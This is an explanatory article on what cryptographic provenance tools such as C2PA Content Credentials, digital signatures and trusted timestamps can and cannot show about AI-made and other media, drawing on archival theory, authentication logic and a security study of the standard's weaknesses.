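# What cryptographic provenance can and cannot establish about the truth of AI content

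## What is the difference between knowing where content came from and knowing that it is true?

Content provenance is the record of who or what made a piece of digital content, when, and how it has changed since. Anyone can now use generative AI to produce a convincing photograph, voice recording or news report, and the ordinary information inside a file, such as the date and camera model in a phone picture, is easy to edit. Publishers, software companies and governments have begun to protect provenance records with cryptography. The main tools are digital signatures, trusted timestamps and watermarks. They give evidence about origin and about integrity, which means that the protected data have not changed since someone signed them.

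A photograph, caption or paragraph is accurate if it matches the facts. A file can have a complete, intact history and still be inaccurate.

### The basic tools

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different one. If the hash function is secure, nobody can in practice construct two different files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

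A digital signature is a value computed with a secret key that anyone can check with the matching public key. To sign a photograph, a news agency's software hashes the file and combines the hash with the agency's secret key. A reader's software hashes the file again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the new hash. If it does, someone holding the secret key signed exactly this file. The reader can conclude that the signer was the agency only if the agency has kept its key secret, because anyone who steals the key can produce signatures indistinguishable from the agency's.

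A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a signed statement by an organisation, called the certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or product. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, describes the authority's job as due diligence on the real-world identity of whoever applies. Web browsers rely on the same type of certificate when they open a secure page.

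However, anyone can set up a certificate authority and issue certificates in any name. Checking software therefore uses a trust list of certificate issuers whose signatures it accepts. People decide who goes on that list and under what rules, so even identifying who signed something depends partly on institutions as well as mathematics.

A trusted timestamp is a third party's signed statement that certain data existed at a given time, so nobody has to rely on the clock of whoever signed the content. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, which a matching detector can find even after the file has lost any attached record. A fingerprint is a short code computed from how content looks or sounds. Unlike a hash, it stays nearly the same after small edits, so software can use it to find near-copies in a database.

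### C2PA

Most current work on signed provenance follows one open standard, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. According to its founding announcement (C2PA, 2021), the coalition combined the technical work of two earlier efforts. The Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, was building a way for creators to claim authorship of their work and for audiences to see its history. Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC, came out of news production and attached signals to news items to demonstrate their integrity.

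The standard's original purpose explains much of what it does. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft research report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), the company's early prototype was meant to ensure that news from a trusted source reached the public without anyone tampering with it. Labelling AI-generated material came later. The designers were worried about forged BBC reports and genuine ones that someone had doctored. They assumed that the audience already had a source it trusted.

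C2PA's news archive dates the first draft of the standard to September 2021 and the first full version to January 2022. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee during 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, extended the standard to live video and plain text files. By July the standard had reached version 2.4, which C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists as current. That month, the coalition reported more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

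A provenance record made to the standard is publicly called a Content Credential. It is a signed block of data, the manifest, that usually travels inside the file. In the C2PA guidance, a credential is "valid" if it is intact and matches the file, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the coalition's trust list. Checking tools display these words, which describe the credential and its signer, not whether what the picture shows is true.

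### Four questions about one photograph

Suppose a news agency publishes a photograph of a flooded street with the caption "the bridge has collapsed". The agency signs the image and caption together and obtains a trusted timestamp. A reader can then ask four separate questions: whether the agency issued them, whether they existed at the stated time, whether they have stayed the same since the agency signed them, and whether they are accurate.

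The reader's software confirms that the signature matches the file, that the certificate names the agency and traces back to an issuer on the trust list, and that the timestamp is 2:10 p.m. on Tuesday. These checks show that the agency issued the item, that it existed by then, and that nobody has changed it since.

But the bridge is still standing. After taking the picture, the photographer heard from a resident that the bridge had fallen, and wrote the caption without walking the last three hundred metres to look. The file still passes every check because the software examines only the file, the signature, the timestamp and the certificates. It would pass whether or not the bridge had fallen, so the reader can't tell from the result whether the caption is true.

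A wrong caption is the simplest way for the item to mislead with a perfect signature. In other cases every pixel is genuine and no word need be false:

- The scene may be staged. A film crew flooded the street with pumps, and the photographer recorded real water on a real road.
- The event may be old. An editor took the picture from the archive, where it had lain since a flood six years ago, and signed it this morning. The timestamp is correct, since it shows that the file existed this morning. It sets a latest possible date for the photograph and no earliest one.
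- The crop may mislead. Before signing, someone trimmed the frame so that the intact bridge at its left edge disappeared, or so that thirty metres of standing water filled the picture and looked like a drowned district. The signature then protects the cropped version.

A signature check gives the same result for all of these, though some are lies and others are honest mistakes. The staged scene, for example, may have fooled the agency as well as its readers.

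The coalition's own technical working group acknowledged this limit in a white paper, C2PA (2025), which says that a credential can be used to verify that provenance data are intact and come from a signer tied to a known trust list, but not that the data are true. The limit applies to the recorded history as well as to the scene in the picture. If a signer enters "taken with a camera" for an image that a model generated, the signature will protect the false entry as well as it would a true one. Young and colleagues write of the content itself that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of the research literature from Tencent by Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), judges each technique by the particular claim it can support, and treats origin, factual truth, attribution and permission separately. According to the review, a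 valid manifest can support a chain of custody without establishing that the depicted event took place.

Public descriptions have often blurred the difference between origin and truth. In C2PA's 2021 founding announcement, Truepic's chief executive called the project "a vital step in restoring society's shared sense of reality". A more recent example is a trial that the British government's communications service began in October 2026, testing credentials on some of its own digital content. Government Communications' announcement, *Content Credentials*, offers readers a way to check "the origin and integrity of our content", which describes exactly what the technology can do. But it also explains the trial by the public's need to trust information from official channels. A credential on a government chart of hospital waiting times can show that the government issued the chart, but whether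 the waiting times are right depends on how the hospitals counted. The page also tells readers that they can verify that nobody has changed the content "in a misleading way". Software can detect a change, or list the edits that a signer chose to record, but a person has to look at an edit to judge whether it misleads.

Origin can still be good evidence of truth. If an agency's captions have nearly always turned out to be right, confirming that a caption came from that agency is a strong reason to believe it, and finding that it came from an impostor is a reason to disregard it. This evidence depends on the agency's track record, which the reader has to know from somewhere other than the file. Young and colleagues likewise say that how far a person should trust the content depends on how far that person trusts the signer. A reader who has never heard of the signer learns little more than a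 name from even a flawless signature.

Accurate content with no known source is just as common. For example, someone might ask an AI model for a diagram of how floods bring bridges down, then post it with no signature or name. The diagram correctly shows the current digging away the riverbed around the piers until the foundations lose their support, a well-documented cause of bridge failure that engineers call scour. A reader can confirm this in a textbook without knowing who made the diagram or when. The C2PA guidance recommends treating content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, which is reasonable for someone who needs to know the source, but missing credentials are no reason to think the diagram is wrong. Adding a credential that declared the diagram AI-made would establish its origin without changing its accuracy.

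| Question | Tool that bears on it | Signed photograph, bridge still standing | Unsigned AI-made diagram, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the named source issue it? | Signature, certificate and trust list | Yes | No source named |
| Did it exist at the stated time? | Trusted timestamp | Yes | No time stated |
| Has it stayed the same since signing? | Hash and signature | Yes | Nothing to check |
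| Is it accurate? | None of these | No | Yes |

### The same line in archives and courts

Archivists drew this distinction long before people began signing photographs cryptographically. In 1995, *Reliability and Authenticity*, by the archival scholar Luciana Duranti, defined a record as authentic when it is the document it claims to be, and as reliable when people can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. In her example, a reliable certificate of citizenship can stand for the fact that the person is a citizen. Proof of authenticity shows that no one altered or replaced a record after it was completed, but it doesn't make the record any more reliable than it was when it was made. Duranti wrote that an electronic message created without any controlled procedure does not become reliable because someone seals it electronically or time-stamps it.

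In her account, a record's reliability depends on how complete its form is and how much control there is over how people create it. She compares two copies of a manager's memo. The manager signs one by hand and sends it through the records office, and emails the other directly to the employee. Both are originals, but the employee can act on the signed one, while the emailed one needs verifying. A copy can even be more reliable than its original. In Roman municipalities, officials copied private agreements into public registers, and this public procedure gave the entries a standing that the private papers lacked.

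Duranti (2004) returned to the subject in *Definition of Electronic Records in the Public Sector and Their Reliability*, after governments had begun to legislate on digital signatures. The paper classes these signatures as electronic seals. Like ancient seals, they verify where a record came from and that it is intact, and they make it hard for the signer to disown the record. The paper defines authenticity as the trustworthiness of a record as a record, and reliability as the trustworthiness of its content, for which the creator alone is responsible. In the flooded street example, the signature serves as the seal. Reliability would have come from the photographer walking to the bridge, or from an editor calling the highways department before publishing.

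Reliability, in Duranti's sense, describes how people made a record, and a careful process can still produce an inaccurate one. She says only that documents that are both reliable and authentic "can be presumed to be truthful", and later evidence may overturn that presumption. She also warned in 1995 that record-keepers were putting great effort into electronic seals and time stamps while making records more carelessly, and that authentic but unreliable records would be useless.

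Courts also treat origin and truth as separate questions. In common-law systems, a party offering a document in evidence must first authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims it is. Authentication does not oblige anyone to believe the contents, and hearsay rules also apply if the party wants to use an out-of-court statement to prove what it asserts. In a presentation on digital records, Duranti (2009) described how digital forensics sorts computer files along similar lines. Emails, word-processed documents and chat messages contain human statements, so courts treat them as hearsay and test them for truthfulness and accuracy. Program output contains no human statement, so courts assess its authenticity by how the program functioned.

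The flood photograph includes both machine output, in the camera's automatic log of the exposure, and a person's statement, in the caption "The bridge has collapsed." A signature could help the agency show in court that this is the item it published on Tuesday. But a judge who admitted it on that basis would not have found that the bridge fell, and a jury could still disbelieve the caption.

### Epistemic security

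Emergency services, voters and markets act on reports like the one about the bridge, usually without being able to check them firsthand. Researchers call the protection of the processes behind such reports epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a study of how democracies make decisions in a crisis, originally defined the term as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. The study used hypothetical crises developed in workshops and presented epistemic security as a task that spans many fields and institutions. Later writers have broadened the term somewhat. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* reports on a study from the think tank Demos and the Center for Emerging Technology and Security that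 applies it to information ecosystems, supply chains and infrastructure.

Of the pressures that Seger and colleagues identified, provenance tools bear most directly on the growing difficulty of judging whether an individual source deserves trust, because a signature at least establishes which source it is. A signature doesn't change the attention economy the study also describes, in which catching the eye can come at the expense of truth, or the insular communities that reject whatever challenges their views. Within the definition itself, signatures and timestamps help with distribution, by exposing tampering on the way, and with assessment, by letting a reader connect a report to its issuer's record. They can't show whether anyone walked to the bridge, because that is part of producing the information, which is over before the agency signs.

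## What does a valid Content Credential prove?

A valid Content Credential shows that someone holding a particular secret key signed a list of statements about a file, and that neither the statements nor the protected parts of the file have changed since. It doesn't show that the statements are true.

### Inside the manifest

A manifest has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file. The claim lists those assertions, with a hash of each. The claim signature is the signer's digital signature on the claim. The technical specification for version 2.3, C2PA (2026), requires an ordinary manifest to include an assertion about actions, which records whether the signer created the file or opened an existing one. The manifest must also include a hard binding, which is an assertion that holds a hash of the file.

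Suppose the photographer in the flooded street used a camera that signs its pictures, and an editor at the agency trimmed a strip of sky before publishing. The published file then holds two manifests, which in simplified form look like this:

```
MANIFEST 2 (newest)
  signer:    the agency's publishing system
  software:  NewsDesk 4.1
  created assertions
    actions:       opened, cropped, published
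    ingredient:    Manifest 1 (parent), its hash, result of checking it
    hard binding:  hash of the cropped picture
  gathered assertions
    caption:       "The bridge has collapsed"
  claim signature, certificates, trusted timestamp

MANIFEST 1
  signer:    the camera
  software:  camera firmware
  created assertions
    actions:       created (source type: digital capture)
    hard binding:  hash of the original picture
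  claim signature, certificates
```

The source type tells camera pictures and AI output apart. An image generator that follows the standard enters a different value there.

If someone changes one letter of the caption, its hash no longer matches the hash in the claim. If the forger then corrects the hash in the claim, the agency's signature no longer matches the claim, and only the agency's secret key can produce a new valid signature. The hard binding protects the picture in the same way, but its hash has to skip the manifest, which sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. The skipped parts of the file are called exclusion ranges, and the signer may add others, for example for the location data that a phone writes into its pictures.

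Cropping changed the pixels, so the camera's hash doesn't match the published picture. The agency's software therefore made a new manifest and listed the camera's manifest as an ingredient. A reader can still check the camera's signature but usually can't check its hash, because the original picture is usually not in the file, as C2PA notes in its explainer for the general public. The reader instead relies on the agency's software, which checked the original when the editor opened it and recorded the result. If someone had already cropped the picture in a program that ignores credentials, the next signer implicitly vouches for that crop too, according to the explainer.

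The claim lists created and gathered assertions separately because the signer isn't responsible for everything in a manifest. Created assertions are the signer's own statements, while gathered assertions come from somewhere else. The specification's example of a gathered assertion is information that a person typed in, so a caption typed by the photographer would be one. The agency's signature protects the caption's wording, but the standard doesn't attribute the caption to the agency. Similarly, the signer isn't responsible for a GPS position in the file's ordinary metadata, even if the hash covers it, but is responsible for one that it copies into a created assertion.

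### What a validator checks

The specification lists the checks in no particular order, although a validator has to look for a timestamp before it decides whether to trust the certificate. One workable sequence is:

1. The validator finds the newest manifest and reads its claim. It rejects a manifest that has two claims, lacks a required field or has no hard binding. This rules out a garbled or ambiguous record.
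2. It checks the signature on the claim against the public key in the certificate. A match rules out any change to the claim since signing, and any signer who lacked the secret key.
3. It looks for a trusted timestamp, which fixes the date on which it judges the certificate. This rules out a signature from outside the certificate's period of validity. If the timestamp is missing or faulty, the validator uses today's date.
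4. It traces the certificate to an issuer on a trust list. This rules out a certificate that an impostor made at home in the agency's name.
5. It looks for signs that the issuer has revoked the certificate, meaning withdrawn it early, perhaps because someone stole the key. A clear answer rules out a key that the issuer had already withdrawn when the signer used it. The signer can store the issuer's answer in the manifest. Otherwise the validator may ask the issuer online, but doesn't have to.
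6. It hashes every assertion and compares the results with the claim. This rules out an altered, swapped or added assertion.
7. It checks the manifests of any ingredients. This rules out tampering with the recorded history, though the validator can't compare that history with an original picture it doesn't have.
8. It hashes the file, leaving out the exclusion ranges, and compares the result with the hard binding. This rules out a change to the protected bytes. It also exposes anyone who has moved a genuine manifest onto a different picture.

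Each result comes with a code. A failure code means that the validator must reject the manifest, while an informational code doesn't affect its validity. A skipped online revocation check, a faulty timestamp and extra exclusion ranges produce only informational codes, so a reader who sees just the word "valid" may never learn of them.

### From "the agency says so" to "it is so"

Every one of these checks compares data with other data. A logic that Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham published in 1989, in *A Logic of Authentication*, makes it possible to state exactly what is missing between a signed statement and a true one. They wanted to work out what computers on a network could justifiably believe after exchanging messages. Three of their rules, applied to the flood photograph, are:

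- If a reader believes that a public key belongs to the agency, and sees statement P with a signature that fits the key, the reader may conclude that the agency once said P.
- If the reader also believes that P is recent, the reader may conclude that the agency believes P.
- If the agency believes P, and the reader believes that the agency has jurisdiction over P, meaning that it is an authority on whether P is true, the reader may believe P.

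The rule about recent statements assumes that the agency is sincere. That is reasonable for a well-behaved server, but a reader of news can't always assume it.

Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, used a shorter notation. "K says P" means that K, which can be a key or its owner, has made statement P. "K controls P" means that if K says P, then P is true, so it covers both sincerity and knowledge. The jurisdiction rule becomes:

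> K says P
> K controls P
> Therefore, P

A signature establishes "K says P". The reader must assume "K controls P", meaning that K is an authority on P, because any claim to that effect in the file would be just another statement signed by some key. If a press council signs a statement that the agency is an authority on floods, the reader has "the council says (the agency controls P)" and must still assume that the council is an authority on news agencies.

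A validator that uses a trust list assumes that each issuer on it is an authority on who owns which key. If a listed issuer says that a key belongs to a news agency, the validator accepts that it does. Being on the list doesn't make an issuer an authority on other subjects, such as whether a flood happened. Since version 2.0, C2PA has intended its own trust list for certificates issued to hardware and software. To identify a signer as a news organisation, a validator may need another list, such as one kept by a journalists' association.

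How reasonable the jurisdiction assumption is depends on the statement. Take three that a signer might enter among its created assertions.

The claim "This file left our server" is about the signer's own conduct. The agency runs the server and can log every file that leaves it, so hardly anyone is in a better position to know. The signature is also strong evidence that the agency's system handled the file. The assumption fails if someone has stolen the key, or if the agency has a reason to lie about what it published.

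The claim "our model made this" is also about the signer's own equipment. An AI company that signs each image as its model produces it is a good authority on where that image came from. The reader still has to assume that the company is honest and that its system doesn't sign anything else by mistake, such as a photograph a customer uploaded. To support the claim "our model did not make this", the company would need reliable records of everything the model had produced. It has no special knowledge of whether someone else's model made a picture.

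The claim "This street is flooded" is about a place that the agency's server can't observe. The agency's authority on that claim depends on whether it had somebody there, how carefully that person looked, and how often its earlier reports were right. Even with the same key and signature on both claims, a reader might reasonably accept the agency's word about the flood, because the photographer was standing in the water, but not about the bridge, which the photographer never went to see.

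The jurisdiction rule is all or nothing, but readers usually trust a source to some degree. Probability theory has a graded version:

odds of a flood after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if there is a flood ÷ chance of the report if there is none)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the street is flooded, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the agency would report a flood 90% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there isn't, its report multiplies the odds by 90, raising them to 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. If an anonymous account would report a flood 90% of the time when there is one and 45% of the time when there isn't, its report only doubles the odds, raising the probability to about 18%. A signature lets the reader use the agency's figures, which come from its past reports, instead of a stranger's.

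The C2PA specification leaves consumers to decide whether a credential's assertions are true, using the signer's identity and other signals. Its diagram of the trust model shows the consumer in dashed lines because the model doesn't specify that role. The C2PA explainer adds that a credential conveys trust from creator to consumer only if the two already have a trust relationship, which exists outside the standard.

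The specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can cryptographically verify as free from tampering. Many people would take the word to mean that a picture shows something that really happened, so the coalition's name can mislead them about what a valid credential proves.

### An outside test of the standard

Everything so far assumes that the first line, "K says P", is secure. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that it often isn't. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the US National Security Agency and the forensics firm Hacker Factor. Neal Krawetz, who founded Hacker Factor, runs a photo-analysis service and has evaluated C2PA since 2021, according to a UMBC talk announcement (2026).

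The researchers studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance program, through which C2PA certifies products. They also carried out the first formal analysis of the standard's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers model a protocol mathematically and work out which sequences of messages its rules allow, including those in which an attacker interferes.

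They measured the standard against five goals. By their reading, C2PA claims only two of them:

- Claim integrity: validators can detect tampering with the credential.
- Weak file integrity: validators can detect changes to the file outside the exclusion ranges.

They argue that any provenance system also needs three more:

- Timestamp agreement: the signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
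- Validator consistency: certified validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists agree on whether a claim is valid.
- Strong file integrity: validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. Their main reason is that validators don't have to check for revoked certificates, so an attacker with a stolen key can keep signing after the issuer has revoked the certificate. This conclusion depends partly on whether one assumes that attackers have the secret keys. C2PA's security guidance assumes they don't, though they may try to get them. On that assumption, the hashes and signatures reveal changes to the protected data, and the researchers accept that the underlying cryptography is well tested. But revocation exists for cases where a key has leaked, and we should expect some leaks in a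 system meant for millions of devices.

The researchers also found that validators gave conflicting results, both on whether a credential was valid and on whether AI had made the picture. In one case, Adobe's Inspect tool marked a picture's signature as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified validator, marked it as invalid. The camera maker had revoked the certificate behind that signature months earlier, but neither tool showed the revocation.

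The specification itself allows some disagreement between validators. Suppose a manifest contains no stored response about whether its certificate has been revoked. One validator queries the issuer online, finds that the certificate has been revoked, and rejects the manifest. Another skips this query, which is optional, and reports the same manifest as valid. Validators may also support different versions of the standard and ignore parts of a manifest that they don't recognise.

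Exclusion ranges led to another problem. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, a certified product, put a picture's GPS position in an exclusion range, so the phone's signature didn't cover it. In the notation of the logic, there was never a "K says" for that location. When the researchers changed the position in such a picture, Proofmode Verify, a certified validator, didn't detect the change and displayed the false location. Someone who sees a place name beside a valid credential will naturally assume that the credential protects it, so a journalist trying to establish which street was under water could be badly misled.

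Certification didn't catch these problems. Golaszewski and colleagues report that the program relies largely on what companies say about their own products, without examining how a product works or reading its source code, and that it sets no security requirements for validators. C2PA describes the program more favourably, as helping to ensure that products showing its badge handle authenticity data accurately. According to the coalition's 2025 white paper, applicants must sign a legal agreement and provide evidence of conformance, and the program allows for third-party testing. Such paperwork can expose a poor design, but it is much less likely to expose a validator that gives the wrong answer, which is the problem the researchers found by trying the validators.

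The examples show that these failures can happen, but not how common they are. The researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

The researchers say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, and that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They had blamed some of the contradictions on missing version numbers, and seemingly in response, version 2.3 lets a manifest state which version of the standard it follows. However, the field is optional, and validators may ignore it.

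C2PA does not appear to have replied publicly to the study. No headline in its news archive up to the end of July 2026 mentions a reply, but the archive may be incomplete, since it doesn't list version 2.4 either. The closest thing to a reply is the 2025 white paper, which predates the study and responds to earlier criticism. It argues that C2PA's type of certificate has been used for more than 30 years, including in web browsers and signed PDF files. That history supports the choice of certificate but doesn't address the finding that validators can ignore a certificate's revocation.

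### Which of these problems can engineering fix?

Most of the flaws the study found have a technical remedy, and the researchers propose several. Fixing some of the flaws involves a trade-off with privacy. For example, when a validator checks with an issuer whether a certificate has been revoked, an observer may be able to tell which picture someone is looking at, so the specification makes this check optional. The researchers propose letting validators download a list of all revoked certificates instead, which reveals much less about any one picture. The specification forbids signing software from using such lists, on the grounds that they are large and slow to download.

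Location data raise a similar conflict because, to protect someone, a photographer may need to remove the location before publishing. Leaving the location outside the signature makes it easy to remove but just as easy to forge. The researchers suggest using additional signatures to record the removal. The standard also has a redaction procedure, which lets a later signer delete certain assertions and records that something was removed. A camera could therefore put the location in a signed assertion, and a later signer could redact it if needed.

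| Problem | Line of the argument it weakens | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts a revoked certificate | K says P | Compulsory revocation checks |
| Attacker replaces a timestamp | K says P, at that time | Bind the timestamp to the signed content |
| Validators disagree | K says P | Stricter common rules and tests |
| Location data lie outside the hash | K says P | Sign the whole file, and record removals |
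| Certified product breaks the rules | K says P | Independent security audits |
| Signer is mistaken or lying | K controls P | Evidence from outside the credential |

If C2PA adopted every remedy in the table except the last, validators would all agree about the flood photograph and detect any change to its bytes, and a stolen key would stop working as soon as the issuer revoked it. Readers could be more confident that the caption came from the agency's system, but the caption would still be wrong.

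Golaszewski and colleagues also recommend linking credentials to reputation and fact-checking services, and directing readers to a file's original source. These measures could help with the last row of the table by giving readers the agency's track record and an independent check on the caption.

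## Can cryptography show when something was made?

Cryptography can show that a file existed by a certain time and, with an extra step, that someone signed it after a certain time. Neither result shows when the scene in a picture took place, which may have been years before the signature.

### How a timestamp authority works

C2PA's trusted timestamps follow an internet standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *RFC 3161*. The process has four steps:

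1. The news agency's software hashes the data and sends only the hash to a timestamp authority.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, then adds the time and a serial number.
3. It signs all of this with a key that it uses for nothing else, and returns the result, called a token.
4. The agency's software checks that the token contains the hash it sent. Anyone who has the data can repeat this check later.

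The standard forbids the authority from examining the hash any further or naming the customer in the token. The authority never sees the picture, so it vouches only for when the hash arrived.

To time-stamp a Content Credential, the software sends a hash of the agency's signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the time. Because the signature covers the picture, the token shows that both existed by that time. If someone later steals the agency's key and the issuer revokes the certificate on Friday, a token from Tuesday still shows that the signature on the flood photograph is older than the revocation.

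All of this depends on the authority being honest and keeping its key secure. A dishonest authority could sign a false time, and a thief with its key could issue tokens for any date. Adams and colleagues warn that after such a theft, nobody can trust any token signed with that key, although a log of all the tokens the authority issued may help tell real ones from forgeries. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys.

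### Reducing reliance on one authority

Ten years earlier, Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, had looked for a timestamp that would be correct even if the service issuing it was dishonest. In their linking scheme, every certificate contains information from the one before. Certificate number n is:

> Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)
> Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

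Here t is the time, ID identifies the customer, y is the hash of the customer's document and H is a hash function. Since Lₙ contains a hash of the previous link, each certificate depends on all the earlier ones.

Suppose the flood photograph is request number 5,001 on Tuesday. The certificate for request 5,002 contains the photograph's hash. On Friday, the service can't insert a new picture into Tuesday's sequence, because Tuesday's customers already have their certificates and none of them contains the new picture's hash. It can't issue a certificate dated next month either, because that certificate would have to contain requests nobody has sent yet. Anyone who doubts the photograph's date can ask the next customer for a certificate, then the one after that. The service could cheat only by preparing a false chain longer than anyone would check.

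Linking works only if enough customers keep their certificates. Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. It uses the document's hash to select several witnesses, effectively at random, and each of them signs the hash and the time. A forger would need a document whose hash selected only dishonest witnesses. If half of all possible witnesses were dishonest and each document needed 50 signatures, the forger would have to try about 2⁵⁰ hashes on average, or roughly a million billion.

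Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced the work needed to check timestamps. Their software combines the hashes of many documents in pairs, then repeats the process with the results until one hash remains. For a million documents, each owner has to keep only 20 other hashes to prove that their document contributed to the final one. They proposed printing a final hash in newspapers every day, because a forger would then have to alter library copies in many places.

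The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to the blog post *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020), which includes photographs from 2018 of Surety's hash in the *New York Times*. The paper that introduced Bitcoin cites both timestamping papers. A public ledger such as Bitcoin's can replace the newspaper because thousands of computers keep copies of the record, so no single company can rewrite it. Anyone can add a document's hash to the ledger and later show that the document existed when the hash was recorded, although the times in Bitcoin's ledger are only approximate.

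These methods make it harder to lie about when somebody obtained a timestamp. But Haber and Stornetta pointed out that if any time can pass between making a document and stamping it, a timestamp can only set a latest possible date for the document. If someone stamped the archive picture of the old flood this morning, even the most secure ledger would show only that the picture existed by this morning.

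### Setting an earliest date

Bayer and colleagues explained that to show a document was made after a given moment, its maker has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then. A long random number works well if a public service announces a new one every minute or so and keeps a record of them. The number needs so many possible values that a forger can't prepare a version for each. A coin toss would be useless, because the forger could make two versions the day before and throw one away. The service must also keep each number secret until it announces it. A signer who doesn't want to rely on one service can include numbers from several.

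Suppose a service publishes a random value at 12:00. The agency's software puts it into a package with the flood photograph and caption, and signs the package. It then hashes the package and signature together, and a timestamp authority stamps the hash at 12:07. Nobody could have signed that value before 12:00, and the signature existed by 12:07, so the agency signed the package in those seven minutes.

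The random value sets an earliest date only for things made using it, such as the signature. The picture in the package may be years older, because taking it didn't require the value. An editor could put the same archive photograph into a new package every day, each with that day's value and a correct timestamp.

| What the reader wants to date | No earlier than | No later than |
|---|---|---|
| The signature on the package | 12:00 | 12:07 |
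| The picture file | No limit | 12:07 |
| A picture file in which the value is visible | 12:00 | 12:07 |
| The scene in that picture, apart from the value | No limit if someone could have added the value | 12:07 |

The last two rows describe an old technique. Kidnappers have photographed hostages holding that day's newspaper to show that they were still alive. The photographer could likewise write the 12:00 value on a board, stand it in the floodwater and take a picture. The finished image must then date from after 12:00, because its pixels show the value.

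Whether the flood does too depends on how hard it is to add a board to an old photograph. Before generative editing, a forger had to match the light, the perspective and the board's reflection in the water by hand. This was difficult to do convincingly in seven minutes, and a video needed the same work in frame after frame. An image model can now add the board in seconds, so a short time limit rules out far fewer forgeries. Requiring the board still catches someone who reuses old footage without editing it, but a forger can add one with an ordinary editing program or film a screen with a board in front of it.

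Haber and Stornetta described one situation in which the limits apply to the event itself. A telephone exchange could refuse to connect a call until it had received linking information from the previous call, and pass on new information when the call ended. A series of share trades could be handled the same way. This works because the events take place inside the system that stamps them. An outside event, such as a flood, cannot be made to depend on a random number.

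### Replacing the timestamp in a Content Credential

Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace the timestamp in a Content Credential without a validator detecting it. This is possible because the software signs the claim first, then sends a hash of the signature to a timestamp authority, which returns a timestamp token for that hash. The signature can't cover a token that doesn't exist yet, so the software puts the token in an "unprotected header", a part of the signature block that can change without breaking the signature.

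An attacker could therefore remove Tuesday's token from the flood photograph, send the same signature to a timestamp authority on Thursday and insert the new token. The new token would pass the validator's checks because it matched the signature, came from a trusted authority and fell within the certificate's period of validity. The validator would then display Thursday's date. In the researchers' test, a validator showed the altered dates with no warning that they might not be original. This flaw is one reason C2PA failed the timestamp-agreement goal set by Golaszewski and colleagues.

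If the authority is honest, an attacker can only make the date later. Thursday's token correctly shows that the signature existed by Thursday, but a reader who takes that as the publication date will think the agency published two days later than it did. This matters if a rival claims to have had the picture first. The new date could also fall after the agency's certificate was no longer valid, causing a validator to reject a genuine photograph.

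Backdating a timestamp requires a dishonest authority or a stolen authority key. The C2PA specification doesn't require validators to check whether an authority's certificate has been revoked, so they could keep accepting forged timestamps after the theft became known.

Golaszewski and colleagues propose fixing this with signed timestamped assertions. If the signer obtains a timestamp before signing and includes it among the assertions, the signature covers it, and replacing it invalidates the signature. The timestamp could also help set an earliest date for the signature, since the signer couldn't have included it before the authority issued it.

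Two existing features come close to solving this problem. The C2PA specification lets signers add a "claimed time of signing" that the signature protects, but this time comes from the signer's clock, and validators don't have to check it. The specification also has a timestamp assertion, which can hold tokens for other manifests in the file. However, a validator must skip this assertion if the unprotected header already contains a token that passes the checks, and an attacker's replacement token would pass them.

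### Credentials that expire

If a validator finds no valid timestamp, it checks the certificate against the current date, so the credential stops working when the certificate expires. A valid timestamp lets the credential keep working after that. The specification encourages signers to add a timestamp but doesn't require it.

On 13 January 2025, Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, announced a pilot with Microsoft and Truepic to use Content Credentials on his office's images, according to Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025). Golaszewski and colleagues report that an image from the pilot passed validation that month but failed a year later in two checking tools, although the file hadn't changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and say some credentials have stopped working within months.

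The researchers compare this with US rules that require people to keep election records for 22 months, records of political advertisements for two years and some financial records for 25 months. The Arizona credential failed well before the shortest of these periods would have ended. The legal duty to keep a file doesn't depend on its credential passing a check, but an archive that wants to use the credential as evidence of origin needs it to last at least as long as the file. People can also easily mistake a failure like Arizona's for tampering.

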